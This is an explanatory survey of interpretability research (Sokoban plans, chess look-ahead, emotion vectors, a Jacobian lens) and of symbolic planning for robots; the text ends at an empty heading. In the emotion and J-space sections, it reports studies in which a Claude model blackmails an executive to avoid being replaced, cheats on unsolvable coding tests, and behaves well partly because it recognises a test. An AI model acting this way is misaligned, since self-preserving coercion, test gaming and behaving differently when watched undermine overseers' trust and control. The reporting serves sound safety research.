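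The network keeps 32 numbers per square in each layer, and a linear probe could read both concepts from them. Probes given only the board did much worse, so the probes on the network's activity were not just computing the plan themselves. When the researchers drew the readings on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some levels the agent replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its later moves matched the readings better.

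To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They steered the agent by adding the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. They counted the test as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

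| Direction added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes redirected the agent surprisingly often. Their results had standard deviations of over 30 percentage points, so some random probes must have worked often and others hardly ever. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can turn the agent away from it. The third layer gives the clearest evidence, especially for boxes, where random probes almost never worked. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

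Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network of the same design and found that they could read the plan directly from single channels, without probes. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each containing one number per square. After inspecting all of them by hand, the researchers classified 59 as *path channels*, which record where boxes or the agent will go. Another 16 held the next action or the positions of objects, and 21 had no pattern they could identify.

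They then removed each channel's memory by setting its stored value to zero and recomputing it from the current board, so the channel kept only what the network could work out from that board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5 per cent, while a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. This shows that the agent depends on its own plans, whereas the earlier experiment showed only that it follows a plan someone inserts.

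Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's next move by editing channels according to their labels. This worked 86.3 per cent of the time with the box channels and 53.2 per cent with the agent channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. It worked most often, 99.7 per cent of the time, with channels that only pass on the next action. Ranking representations by the size of their effect would put these channels first, even though they are the least useful for learning why the agent moves as it does.

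Taufeeque and colleagues explain how the network forms its plan. Each layer updates a square using weights that also cover the neighbouring squares. Some weights extend a "push right" route one square further to the right, and others extend it backwards from a target. Weights for going straight are larger than weights for turning, so routes tend to turn only when they can't continue straight. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the route. This erases the route's last few steps and lets an alternative take over.

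This account made a testable prediction. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and long routes faded before they were complete. When the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. This is only one level, but Geiger and colleagues want explanations to lead to this kind of success in new situations. The researchers also found similar channels and weights in four other independently trained networks. They still call their description partial, and the 21 unlabelled channels are among those whose removal reduced performance by 10.5 per cent.

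### A chess network that finds the right move and drops it

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program built on the same principles as AlphaZero, and its network plays well even without search. The network has 15 layers, with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can intervene on one square at a time.

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the chess network Leela considers future moves. They took puzzles with one clearly best line and made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's answer but hardly affected a weaker network. They then copied activity from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. Copying the activity on the square where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect on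 the choice of the current move. Certain attention heads, the components that carry information between squares, passed information from that square to the one where the current move would land. Cutting this single connection also made the right move less likely.

A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), reports signs that Leela looks ahead to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves, and considers alternative branches. The seventh move seems to be close to the limit. The size of the effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle, so "Leela looks seven moves ahead" would be a poor rule for predicting its behavior.

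An expert can't assume that the network will play the first move of a winning line whenever it finds one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would choose at each layer if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, the move read from some middle layer was correct but the network's final choice wasn't. They call these *forgotten puzzles*. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only puzzles in which the network would find all of the player's remaining moves once given the first one.

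The look-ahead itself seemed intact. The tests from the 2024 study gave similar results on forgotten puzzles, though interventions had smaller effects. A second output of the network, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the correct move above the position after the network's chosen move in 97.0 per cent of cases.

Most of the forgotten solutions are risky, with 87.3 per cent involving a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues measured which chess concepts each layer favours and found that the late layers increasingly favour safety over aggression. Steering the network against this tendency recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. However, because most of the solutions are sacrifices, steering towards aggression might recover many of them even if the tendency towards safety didn't cause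 the failure. Other evidence also suggests that the failure happens late in the network. In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ahead just before the last block of the last layer.

The same selection criteria gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. A readable model that always plays the first move of the winning line would agree with the network on all of these and disagree on all 8,648 forgotten ones, for a fidelity of 73 per cent. It would play these puzzles better than the network does, so someone might not notice that it describes the network badly. Most positions in ordinary games aren't puzzles of this kind, and a preference for safe moves is usually sensible in those positions.

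### Emotion concepts and misbehaviour

Researchers have to build their labels for language models from text, because these models have no equivalent of the squares on a board. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) began with 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate". They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, to write 1,200 short stories for each word about a character feeling that emotion. They averaged the model's activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral text, which had been distorting the results. This produced one *emotion vector* per word.

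The vectors respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. In one test, a user said their pain had gone after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and asked for more. When the researchers raised the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became much more active in the later layers, even though the user reported feeling great.

The researchers first tested whether the vectors played a role in the model's preferences. They wrote 64 activities, such as formatting data into tables or helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between two at a time. Every pair appeared in both orders, for a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032 comparisons, to guard against a habit of picking the first option. They turned the choices into Elo scores, as in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated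 "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74).

They then steered with each of 35 emotion vectors on the words describing half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been level with another would now win 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across all 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation (*r* = 0.85). This is much better evidence than a single successful steering result, because measurements taken without steering predicted the effects of steering.

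The pushes were large, though, at half the typical size of the activations in those layers. They were also applied to the description of the activity, so they may partly have changed what the model took the activity to be, for example by making "format data into tables" sound blissful, rather than changing its preference for formatting data.

The later experiments steered the model much less strongly and gave it more serious choices. In one, the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 usually recognises this scenario as a test and never resorts to blackmail, so the researchers used an earlier version. They steered at 5 per cent of the typical size of the model's activity.

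| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering away from "desperate" comes closest to removing the concept. It cut the blackmail rate from 22 per cent to zero, which suggests that ordinary activity along this vector contributes to the blackmail, although subtracting the vector can also push activity below its normal range. Without steering, versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail also tended to activate "desperate" more.

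Seven programming tasks gave a similar result. No honest solution could pass their tests, so the model could either admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases. Steering from strongly against "desperate" to strongly towards it raised the rate of cheating from about 5 to about 70 per cent. The same change in steering for "calm" lowered the rate from about 65 to about 10 per cent. When the model cheated under "desperate" steering, its writing often showed no sign of emotion, so someone who read only the text would have missed the cause.

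Other emotions had less predictable effects. Steering slightly towards "angry" increased blackmail, but steering harder reduced it. At the highest strength, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten with. The rule "more anger, more blackmail" would therefore be wrong above a certain level, and a researcher who measured only blackmail would wrongly conclude that extreme anger makes the model safer. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering away from "nervous" increased it, and the model then expressed fewer moral reservations. So "negative emotion" would be the wrong symbol for the cause of blackmail, even though the emotion vectors differ most along the dimension from positive to negative.

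Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion matters for the next stretch of text, and that the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters. It would therefore also be wrong to define the "desperate" vector as "the assistant is desperate". To look for a lasting emotional state, they trained a probe on dialogues in which characters hid or did not express their feelings. The probe identified the emotion far better than chance in similar dialogues, but the passages of ordinary text that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training examples. They stress that these findings do not imply that the model feels anything.

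### Words a model is disposed to say

The emotion study needed a list of words and thousands of stories. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead derived a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary from its effect on what the model later writes. Their *Jacobian lens* (a Jacobian is a table of rates of change) starts from the running total of activity, *h*, at layer ℓ and position *t* in a text. A small change there alters the final layer's activity at that position and every later one. The lens averages these effects:

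*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*ℓ,*t* over texts, positions *t*, and positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

The matrix *J*ℓ converts activity in layer ℓ into its typical effect on the final layer. The model's own output matrix, *W*, then converts that into a score for each token:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ℓ*h*))

Here norm rescales the activity as the model normally does before its output, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

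The average matters because the effect in a single text mixes what a representation disposes the model to say in general with what the model is using it for at that moment. Suppose that a small push along some direction raises the score of "Paris" by 3 in the one text out of 100 that is about capitals, and raises the score of "France" by 0.5 in 40 of the 100. A researcher who looked only at the text about capitals would label the direction "Paris", but the average effect over all 100 texts is 0.03 for "Paris" and 0.2 for "France". Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts.

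This procedure guarantees only that the directions have some connection to the model's words, so the researchers tested whether the model also reasons with them. For two words with directions *v*₁ and *v*₂, they measured how much of each direction the activity contained and exchanged the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activity unchanged. The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. "Spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer to 6.

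In another swap experiment, the model saw a history of choices between A and B, learned that the latest had made it happy or sad, and had to decide whether to repeat it. Before the model answered, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging the directions for these words reversed the choice in both cases. In a rhyming couplet, replacing the planned last word "fight" with "light" also changed the word before it, from "coming" to "morning".

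Across 50 factual questions with one unspoken intermediate step, swapping one concept for another produced the new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps were less reliable when the same concept had to serve different purposes. For example, replacing France with China should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such types of question about countries, animals, months and numbers, the swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when applied at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

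Gurnee and colleagues call activity made up of a few of these directions (usually no more than 25) the *J-space*. It accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer. They also built directions for the unspoken intermediate steps by averaging activity instead of using the lens, and split each direction into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the rest, which held most of the variation, changed it in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the researchers kept the J-space fixed. As in Lampinen and colleagues' small networks, the amount of variation a part held was a poor guide to how much the model used it.

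### One concept with different roles

The experiment that best separates meaning from use involved eight short passages, none of which named the language it was written in. The researchers gave the model four kinds of task about the passages, and each time they replaced the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. For a Spanish passage, they replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one.

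| Task | After the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Still in fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Still correct |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks. A probe would have found it each time, and an expert would have given it the same correct label. But the model used this representation in only two of the tasks. In the other two, it must have relied on other information about the language, since it kept writing Spanish. An expert who recorded the role of "Spanish" from the question about authors and applied it to all four tasks would be wrong about two of them.

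To see what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed its ten most active directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. They did this over bands of layers of different widths. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to nearly zero. Performance barely declined on sentiment classification, multiple-choice knowledge questions and finding answers in a passage. Summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets were worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems declined much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then stored what the J-space otherwise would have.

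Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. The paper's own results only partly support this. Accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions was unaffected, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words, fell well below the smaller model's. Recognising a fact and producing it may depend on the J-space to different degrees.

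### A replication and its doubts

Anthropic also invited outside experts to respond. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three different assessments. The most useful one for judging the concepts' roles comes from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model.

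The replication found the same main pattern. Swaps weakly affected what the model reported, and swaps between languages worked. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly, Nanda thinks, because of mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. On factual questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step. This is a problem because the directions for "France" and "Paris" may overlap, in which case replacing "France" could change the answer directly, without the model reasoning from the country to its capital.

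Gurnee and colleagues had tested for this in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which makes sense only if the model works out the step first. Nanda finds this evidence convincing for Claude and suspects his questions for Qwen were too easy.

Nanda is more doubtful about an experiment on blackmail, which used the same scenario as the emotion study. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as it read the emails. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour. Nanda objects that the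 removal may simply have stopped the model from writing words like "test", and what a model writes early in its reasoning affects what it does later. He still expects some real effect. A useful control would forbid those words in the output without touching the internal activity, then count the blackmail attempts again.

Nanda also distinguishes finding the variables in a computation from finding the algorithm that computes them, and says the lens does only the first. The swap from "spider" to "ant" shows that a later step uses the animal, but not how the model gets from an animal to its number of legs.

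The other two commentaries are mainly about consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that the brain has a "global workspace", a small store of information that many specialised processes can read. They call the J-space a landmark result because it has a similar function. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out that the paper doesn't identify separate specialised processes in the model, so it is less clear what it would mean to share information with all of them. This also matters for a readable model, because someone who sees "leverage" in the lens knows that many components could read it, but not which of them did.

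### What an average effect leaves out

The lens defines a direction by its average effect on the words the model outputs, so it gives every direction a label and a kind of role at once. An average effect is only one kind of role, and it can be small even when the effect in some cases is large. Suppose that fever adds 1 to the triage score of infants and nothing to anyone else's, and that infants are 2 per cent of patients. Its average effect is 0.02. A ranking of symptoms by average effect would put fever near the bottom, although it may decide the outcome for a feverish baby. If fever raised the score for some patients and lowered it for others, the average could be zero.

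A representation can also guide behaviour without making the model likely to mention it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines at about the right place, which requires some record of the number of characters. But no numbers appeared in the lens as it wrote, so someone reading only the lens would not have known that the model was keeping count. Swapping the directions that represent numbers didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the number of characters, numbers appeared in the lens and the same swap changed the answer.

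The lens's readings are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. It has directions only for single tokens, so it misses many concepts that take several words to express. Nanda's group found that Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared after ambiguous sentences, and steering against them made the model worse at recognising puns and rhymes. These preliminary results suggest that the concepts the lens can find depend partly on how a company happened to divide text into tokens.

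### Which question each study answered

The studies differ in how firmly they establish what a representation stands for. In Sokoban, the definition refers to the agent's later moves, so anyone can check a label by letting the game continue. The label "desperate" can't be checked that way because its definition rests on stories the model wrote, and the experiments on whose emotion the representation tracks show that a plausible label can easily be wrong.

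| Study | Role it measured | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Inserted plans redirect the agent | Whether the agent needs its own plans, and how it makes them |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | Removing plans lowers the solve rate; weights extend and prune routes | What 21 of the 96 channels do |
| Sandmann and colleagues, chess | Look-ahead supports the right move, and late layers can override it | When the override happens in ordinary games |
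| Sofroniew and colleagues, emotions | How rates of blackmail, cheating and stated preferences change with steering | Which other causes matter, and what decides a single case |
| Gurnee and colleagues, J-space | Which tasks use a concept and which don't | How the model computes with it, and roles that no single word captures |

Only the second Sokoban study produced something close to a program that a person could write, with variables for each square and rules for extending and cutting routes. It had the advantage of a small network and a game with well-known rules. The emotion study instead produced a curve relating desperation to the rate of blackmail. A push towards desperation raised that rate from 22 to 72 per cent, which is useful to someone monitoring the model but doesn't predict which runs will end in blackmail. An expert could write "desperation makes blackmail more likely" into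 a readable model, but to predict individual decisions, that readable model would also need the concepts that prevent blackmail in the other 28 per cent of runs.

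## Defining symbols by what planning requires

The methods described so far begin with a representation inside a network and then test what it does. Some robotics researchers instead begin with the choices an agent has to make and derive the symbols those choices require, so every symbol has a role from the start.

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, consider an agent with a fixed set of skills, such as a robot that can already pick up a bottle or drive to a table. Its sensors produce thousands of numbers, but to plan, it only needs to know whether one skill can follow another. They prove that symbols for the states in which each skill can start and the states in which it ends are enough to judge any plan made from those skills, and that any correct method needs this information.

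### Start sets and end sets

A *state* is a complete low-level description of the world at one moment, such as every pixel value and joint angle. A *symbol* is a name for a set of states and a test for whether a state is in that set. "Door open" names all the states in which the door is open, wherever the robot is standing and whatever the lighting. Combining two symbols with "and" names the states that are in both sets.

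Each skill *o* has a *start set* *I*(*o*), which contains the states in which the agent can begin it. The *image* Im(*X*, *o*) is the set of all states in which the agent might find itself after using the skill from somewhere in *X*. A plan is a sequence of skills *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ, and it works if the agent is certain to be able to carry out every step from any state in an initial set *Z*. The test is

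*Z*₀ = *Z*, *Z*ⱼ = Im(*Z*ⱼ₋₁, *o*ⱼ)

the plan works exactly when *Z*ⱼ₋₁ ⊆ *I*(*o*ⱼ) for every step *j*

The sign ⊆ means that every state in the first set is also in the second. Partial overlap is not enough, because the agent might be in a state outside the overlap. A goal counts as a final skill that can start only in goal states.

The proof goes one skill at a time. The agent can be certain of starting the first skill if and only if all of *Z* lies inside *I*(*o*₁). After that skill, *Z*₁ contains exactly the states the agent might be in, so the same argument applies to the second skill and each later one.

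This shows that start sets and images are sufficient. They are also necessary, because the test correctly identifies both the plans that work and the plans that don't, so any other correct test must give the same results. Suppose a skill can start in only one of two states, but a vocabulary describes both states the same way. A test using that vocabulary would give the same result for using the skill in either state, and one of those results would be wrong.

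### A key and a door

Suppose a robot is in a room with a key on a hook and a locked door to a corridor. It has three skills.

| Skill | Start set | End set |
|---|---|---|
| Take key | In the room, key on the hook, door shut or open | In the room, key in hand, door shut or open |
| Open door | In the room, key in hand, door shut | In the room, key in hand, door open |
| Walk through | In the room, door open, key on the hook or in hand | In the corridor, door open, key on the hook or in hand |

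The robot begins in the state (room, key on hook, door shut). One plan is to take the key, open the door and walk through.

1. The initial state is in the start set of "take key". Afterwards the state is (room, key in hand, door shut).
2. This is in the start set of "open door". Afterwards the state is (room, key in hand, door open).
3. This is in the start set of "walk through", so the plan works.

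A plan to take the key and then walk through fails. After the first step, the state is (room, key in hand, door shut), which is not in the start set of "walk through". The planner can detect this without moving the robot or predicting an image.

A camera can easily detect whether the walls are red or white, and a probe could read the colour from the robot's vision network with near-perfect accuracy. But any start set that contains a state with red walls also contains the same state with white walls, and none of the skills changes the colour. Wall colour therefore doesn't affect any of the tests, so it gets no symbol. It is like the temperature unit in the two-unit triage model, except that wall colour never enters the vocabulary.

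Colour would get a symbol if someone gave the robot the goal of reaching a red room, or if its camera couldn't find the key against a red wall. Something like the second case happened in an experiment by Konidaris and colleagues, where a lamp inside a cupboard was so bright that the robot couldn't recognise the bottle there. The position of the lamp's switch therefore became part of the start set for picking up the bottle.

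### Making the sets manageable

Computing images can be arbitrarily hard. If a skill led from every state to a different, unpredictable one, no short list of symbols could describe it. The approach therefore depends on skills whose end states follow a regular pattern.

The easiest skills, such as "drive to the charging point", always end in the same small region. For these, the end set can replace the image, and the only thing to check is whether the end set of one skill lies inside the start set of the next. A computer can check this once for every pair of skills and draw an arrow wherever it holds. Planning then means finding a path along the arrows, without using the sets again.

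"Take key" is not that simple. Its end set includes states in which the door is open, and "open door" can't start there. There would be no arrow from one to the other, and the planner would reject the good plan. The solution is to record which variables each skill changes and to leave the others as they were:

Im(*X*, *o*) = Effect(*o*) ∩ Remainder(*X*, *o*)

Effect(*o*) is the end set, ∩ takes the states that two sets share, and Remainder(*X*, *o*) is *X* without its restrictions on the variables that the skill changes. Taking the key changes only the key's location. If *X* is the initial state, the remainder is "in the room, door shut, key anywhere". Intersecting this with the end set gives (room, key in hand, door shut), which is correct.

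Konidaris and colleagues tried this in a simulated playroom with 33 continuous measurements and 20 skills. They wrote the start and end sets by hand, and a program turned them into 20 symbols and a set of rules. An ordinary planner solved three problems, the longest with a 13-step plan, in two to three milliseconds each. A simpler planner that worked on the sets directly took one to just over three seconds.

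When the sets were learned from examples, small errors could make the planner reject a plan that works. For example, the skill that moves the hand over a button has to end within the range from which the robot can press it. If the learned end set is even slightly too wide, it no longer fits inside the start set for pressing. The researchers therefore replaced the sets with probabilities. Each skill has a distribution over the states in which it might end and, for each state, a probability that it can start there. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance that the whole plan works.

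They used this version on a real two-armed robot that moved a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. After the robot had used its skills 167 times, the system had a set of symbols based on depth images, joint angles and the robot's position. The planner took about five milliseconds on each of two test problems. In one of them, the robot opened the cooler, drove to the cupboard, switched off the lamp and opened the cupboard before it went back for the bottle. It had to work in this order because it couldn't open the cupboard while holding something, and the open cupboard door blocked the switch.

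The symbols were named "symbol0", "symbol1" and so on, and the researchers interpreted them by averaging pictures of the matching states. Some were easy to name, such as "at the cooler". Another stood for a resting position of the arms, which in practice meant that the robot was holding nothing. There was no symbol for "bottle in the cupboard", because the only bottle had to be there if it was in neither the cooler nor the gripper. An expert would probably have added that symbol anyway, and it would be useful if the bottle could also be somewhere else, such as on the floor. An error in compressing the images from a single run also produced a rule in which driving to the cupboard had a 4 per cent chance of flipping the lamp's switch. Anyone who knew what the symbols meant could delete that outcome.

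### Learning symbols from images and graphs

Asai and Fukunaga's Latplan, first published in 2017, learns planning symbols without a full description of each skill. It trains a network to compress an image into a short string of zeros and ones and then rebuild the image from that string. Each position in the string becomes a symbol, and the system learns which symbols each action switches on or off. But the training rewards accurate images, so wall colour could easily get a symbol even if it is irrelevant to planning.

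Bonet and Geffner (2020) started instead from a graph whose nodes are states and whose labelled arrows are actions that lead from one state to another. Keller, Tanneberg and Peters (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning*, summarise the method as turning the search for a planning language that explains the graph into a logic puzzle for a standard solver. The nodes contain no images, so the symbols can reflect only what the actions do. The drawback is that somebody has to supply the graph.

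*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) combines the two ideas. Each example in its data contains an image before an action, a number that identifies the action, and an image afterwards. A network first sorts the images into states, which gives a graph. A solver then assigns each state a string of true-or-false symbols and writes rules for every action, stating what must be true beforehand and what changes. Finally, a classifier learns to predict the symbols for new images.

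Successful actions alone can't teach a system when an action is impossible, because a rule with no conditions would fit every success. Ajith and Chamzas therefore treat an action as probably impossible in any state where it wasn't recorded, but let the solver make exceptions. Among rules that fit equally well, the solver chooses those with the fewest effects, and breaks ties by choosing those with the fewest conditions.

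For photographs of a table with movable objects, the network found 111 states where there were 71. The solver gave the duplicates identical symbols, which left exactly 71 combinations. The resulting plans succeeded every time, compared with 93.5 per cent for a search of the original graph. Plans also succeeded every time in a simple block-stacking task, where an adapted version of Latplan did worse. In a simulated version of the table, however, longer plans succeeded less often, even though the rules reproduced every transition in the data. Rules that fit all the recorded transitions can still be wrong about untried actions.

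### Demonstrations and language models as sources

Keller and colleagues drop the assumption that the skills already exist. Their system receives demonstrations of whole tasks, described by the positions and other properties of the objects, and learns both the symbols and the skills. It looks for relations that stay constant for a while, such as the position of a cup relative to a tray, and groups similar values into candidate *predicates*. A predicate is a symbol with slots for objects, like "*x* is on *y*". The system then chooses the set *P* of predicates that maximises

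(number of distinct stages in the demonstrations) − α × (number of different actions)

The first term favours predicates that divide a task into short, easily learned stages. The second discourages predicates so specific that every demonstration needs its own actions. α sets the balance between the two terms.

Keller and colleagues also rule out any vocabulary that allows a shorter plan than the one a person demonstrated, because they assume that the demonstrations contain no wasted steps. This constraint helps reveal missing symbols. In one task, the robot paints blocks and puts them in a box with a lid. If the vocabulary had no symbol for "lid open", the planner would skip opening the lid, and its plan would be shorter than the demonstration.

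After learning from 300 demonstrations, the system succeeded most of the time in three simulated environments, even with new goals or more objects than in training. A version that replaced the symbolic planner with a neural network failed in those harder cases. People could name every predicate after seeing overlaid images of the states in which it was true, though the tasks involved only a few kinds of object.

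A model that handles both images and text can supply the names from the start. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) has a robot try its skills and records which attempts fail. When the current rules can't distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one, the system shows both to GPT-5 and asks for a predicate that separates them. The system keeps the predicate only if it improves the rules' predictions across all recorded attempts. GPT-5 also judges from images whether each predicate is true.

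They tested this on 50 problems in a simulated kitchen, ten of which were impossible to solve.

| Source of the symbols | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert, who also wrote the rules | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| Yang and colleagues | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| The simulator's own predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| Language model, without contrasting pairs | 23% | 2% | 63% |
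| None (a model picks each action) | 46% | 14% | 20% |

The last column means little by itself, since a version that explored at random also recognised every impossible problem, but only because it hardly ever found a plan. The expert's symbols were clearly better on hard problems, so it may be most practical for a model to propose predicates and an expert to correct them.

The simulator's predicates describe every state completely, yet they did much worse than the expert's on hard problems. A vocabulary can record everything about a kitchen and still have no simple way to express when a skill will work. Yang and colleagues also noticed that most new predicates came from unexplained failures to start a skill. A skill's effect usually needed a symbol only if another skill depended on it, as one would expect from the theory of start and end sets. The exceptions were final steps, such as spreading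 peanut butter.

Even well-chosen symbols are of little use if the robot misreads them. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) gives the example of a book near a robot's gripper, which can look in an image as if the robot is holding it. On simulated household tasks, a planner that gave its symbols probabilities succeeded in 87 per cent of simple tasks, 57 per cent of medium ones and 67 per cent of hard ones. With yes-or-no readings, the figures were 40, 21 and 0 per cent.

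### Explaining why another plan fails

The symbols in these systems are for planning. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) uses symbols to answer a person's questions in that person's own vocabulary. Kambhampati, whose case for symbolic interfaces came up at the start, is a co-author.

A user may ask why an agent follows its plan instead of doing something else. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the agent jumps over a skull to reach a key, and the user asks why it doesn't walk left. The agent may use a neural network or a simulator to predict what its actions do. The method only requires that researchers can try actions in this model and see the results.

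1. The user supplies concepts, and classifiers learn to recognise them.
2. The system runs the user's plan in the agent's model until an action fails.
3. It lists the concepts that are absent at that moment, since any of them might be the missing condition.
4. It tries the same action in many nearby states. Whenever the action works without one of the listed concepts, it crosses that concept off.
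5. It reports a concept that remains. If none remains, it reports that the vocabulary is too small to explain the failure.

In the skull example, moving left fails because it requires "skull not on left", which was false. In the key-and-door example, a user might suggest taking the key and walking through the door. The walk fails in a room with white walls, where "door open", "in the corridor" and "red walls" are all false. The robot can walk through from inside the room, which eliminates "in the corridor". A successful walk in another white room eliminates "red walls", leaving "door open" as the missing requirement.

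When a plan works but costs too much, the system finds the lowest cost of an action among sampled states that share certain concepts. In a modified version of the game, attacking the skull costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20. Any minimum above 20 is enough to show that the alternative costs more than the agent's plan, so the user doesn't need its exact cost. Because the minimum comes from samples, the search may have missed a lower-cost case.

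### How confident an explanation should be

A concept may survive the search just because it is almost always present. The system therefore calculates a probability for each explanation. Let *p* be the initial probability that the concept is a required condition, and *q* the share of all states in which it is present. After the action has worked in *n* sampled states, all with the concept present, the probability is

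*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*ⁿ)

This assumes independent samples and perfect classifiers, while the full method also allows for classifier errors. When *p* is 0.5, five successes raise the probability to 0.9997 if the concept is present in 20 per cent of states, but only to 0.51 if it is present in 99 per cent.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on four failed plans in *Montezuma's Revenge* and on three plans in modified versions of Sokoban. In one version, the player has to turn on a switch before pushing the box. In another, the penalty for pushing is ten times as high when the switch is off, and in the third, it is ten times as high from certain squares. The researchers chose the concepts for *Montezuma's Revenge* themselves. For Sokoban, 13 students played the game and suggested 63 concepts, and the researchers used 50 of them. The classifiers were over 99 per cent accurate on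 average.

The search found the right explanation in all seven cases. Its confidence was above 0.99 for the two explanations based on cost, but only just above 0.5 for three of the four in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The missing conditions there, such as "not on the rope", are true almost everywhere, so seeing them in successful attempts was weak evidence, and the search reached the right explanation by eliminating all the others.

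That would be a problem if the true condition were not in the vocabulary. A concept that is nearly always present could then remain a candidate by default, and the user would receive a false explanation instead of a warning. The search also only samples states and never changes one concept while holding the rest fixed. If every successful walk through the door happened to be in a red room, "red walls" would remain a candidate alongside "door open". As with networks, the remedy is to find or construct two states that differ only in the suspected condition.

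### What the users gained

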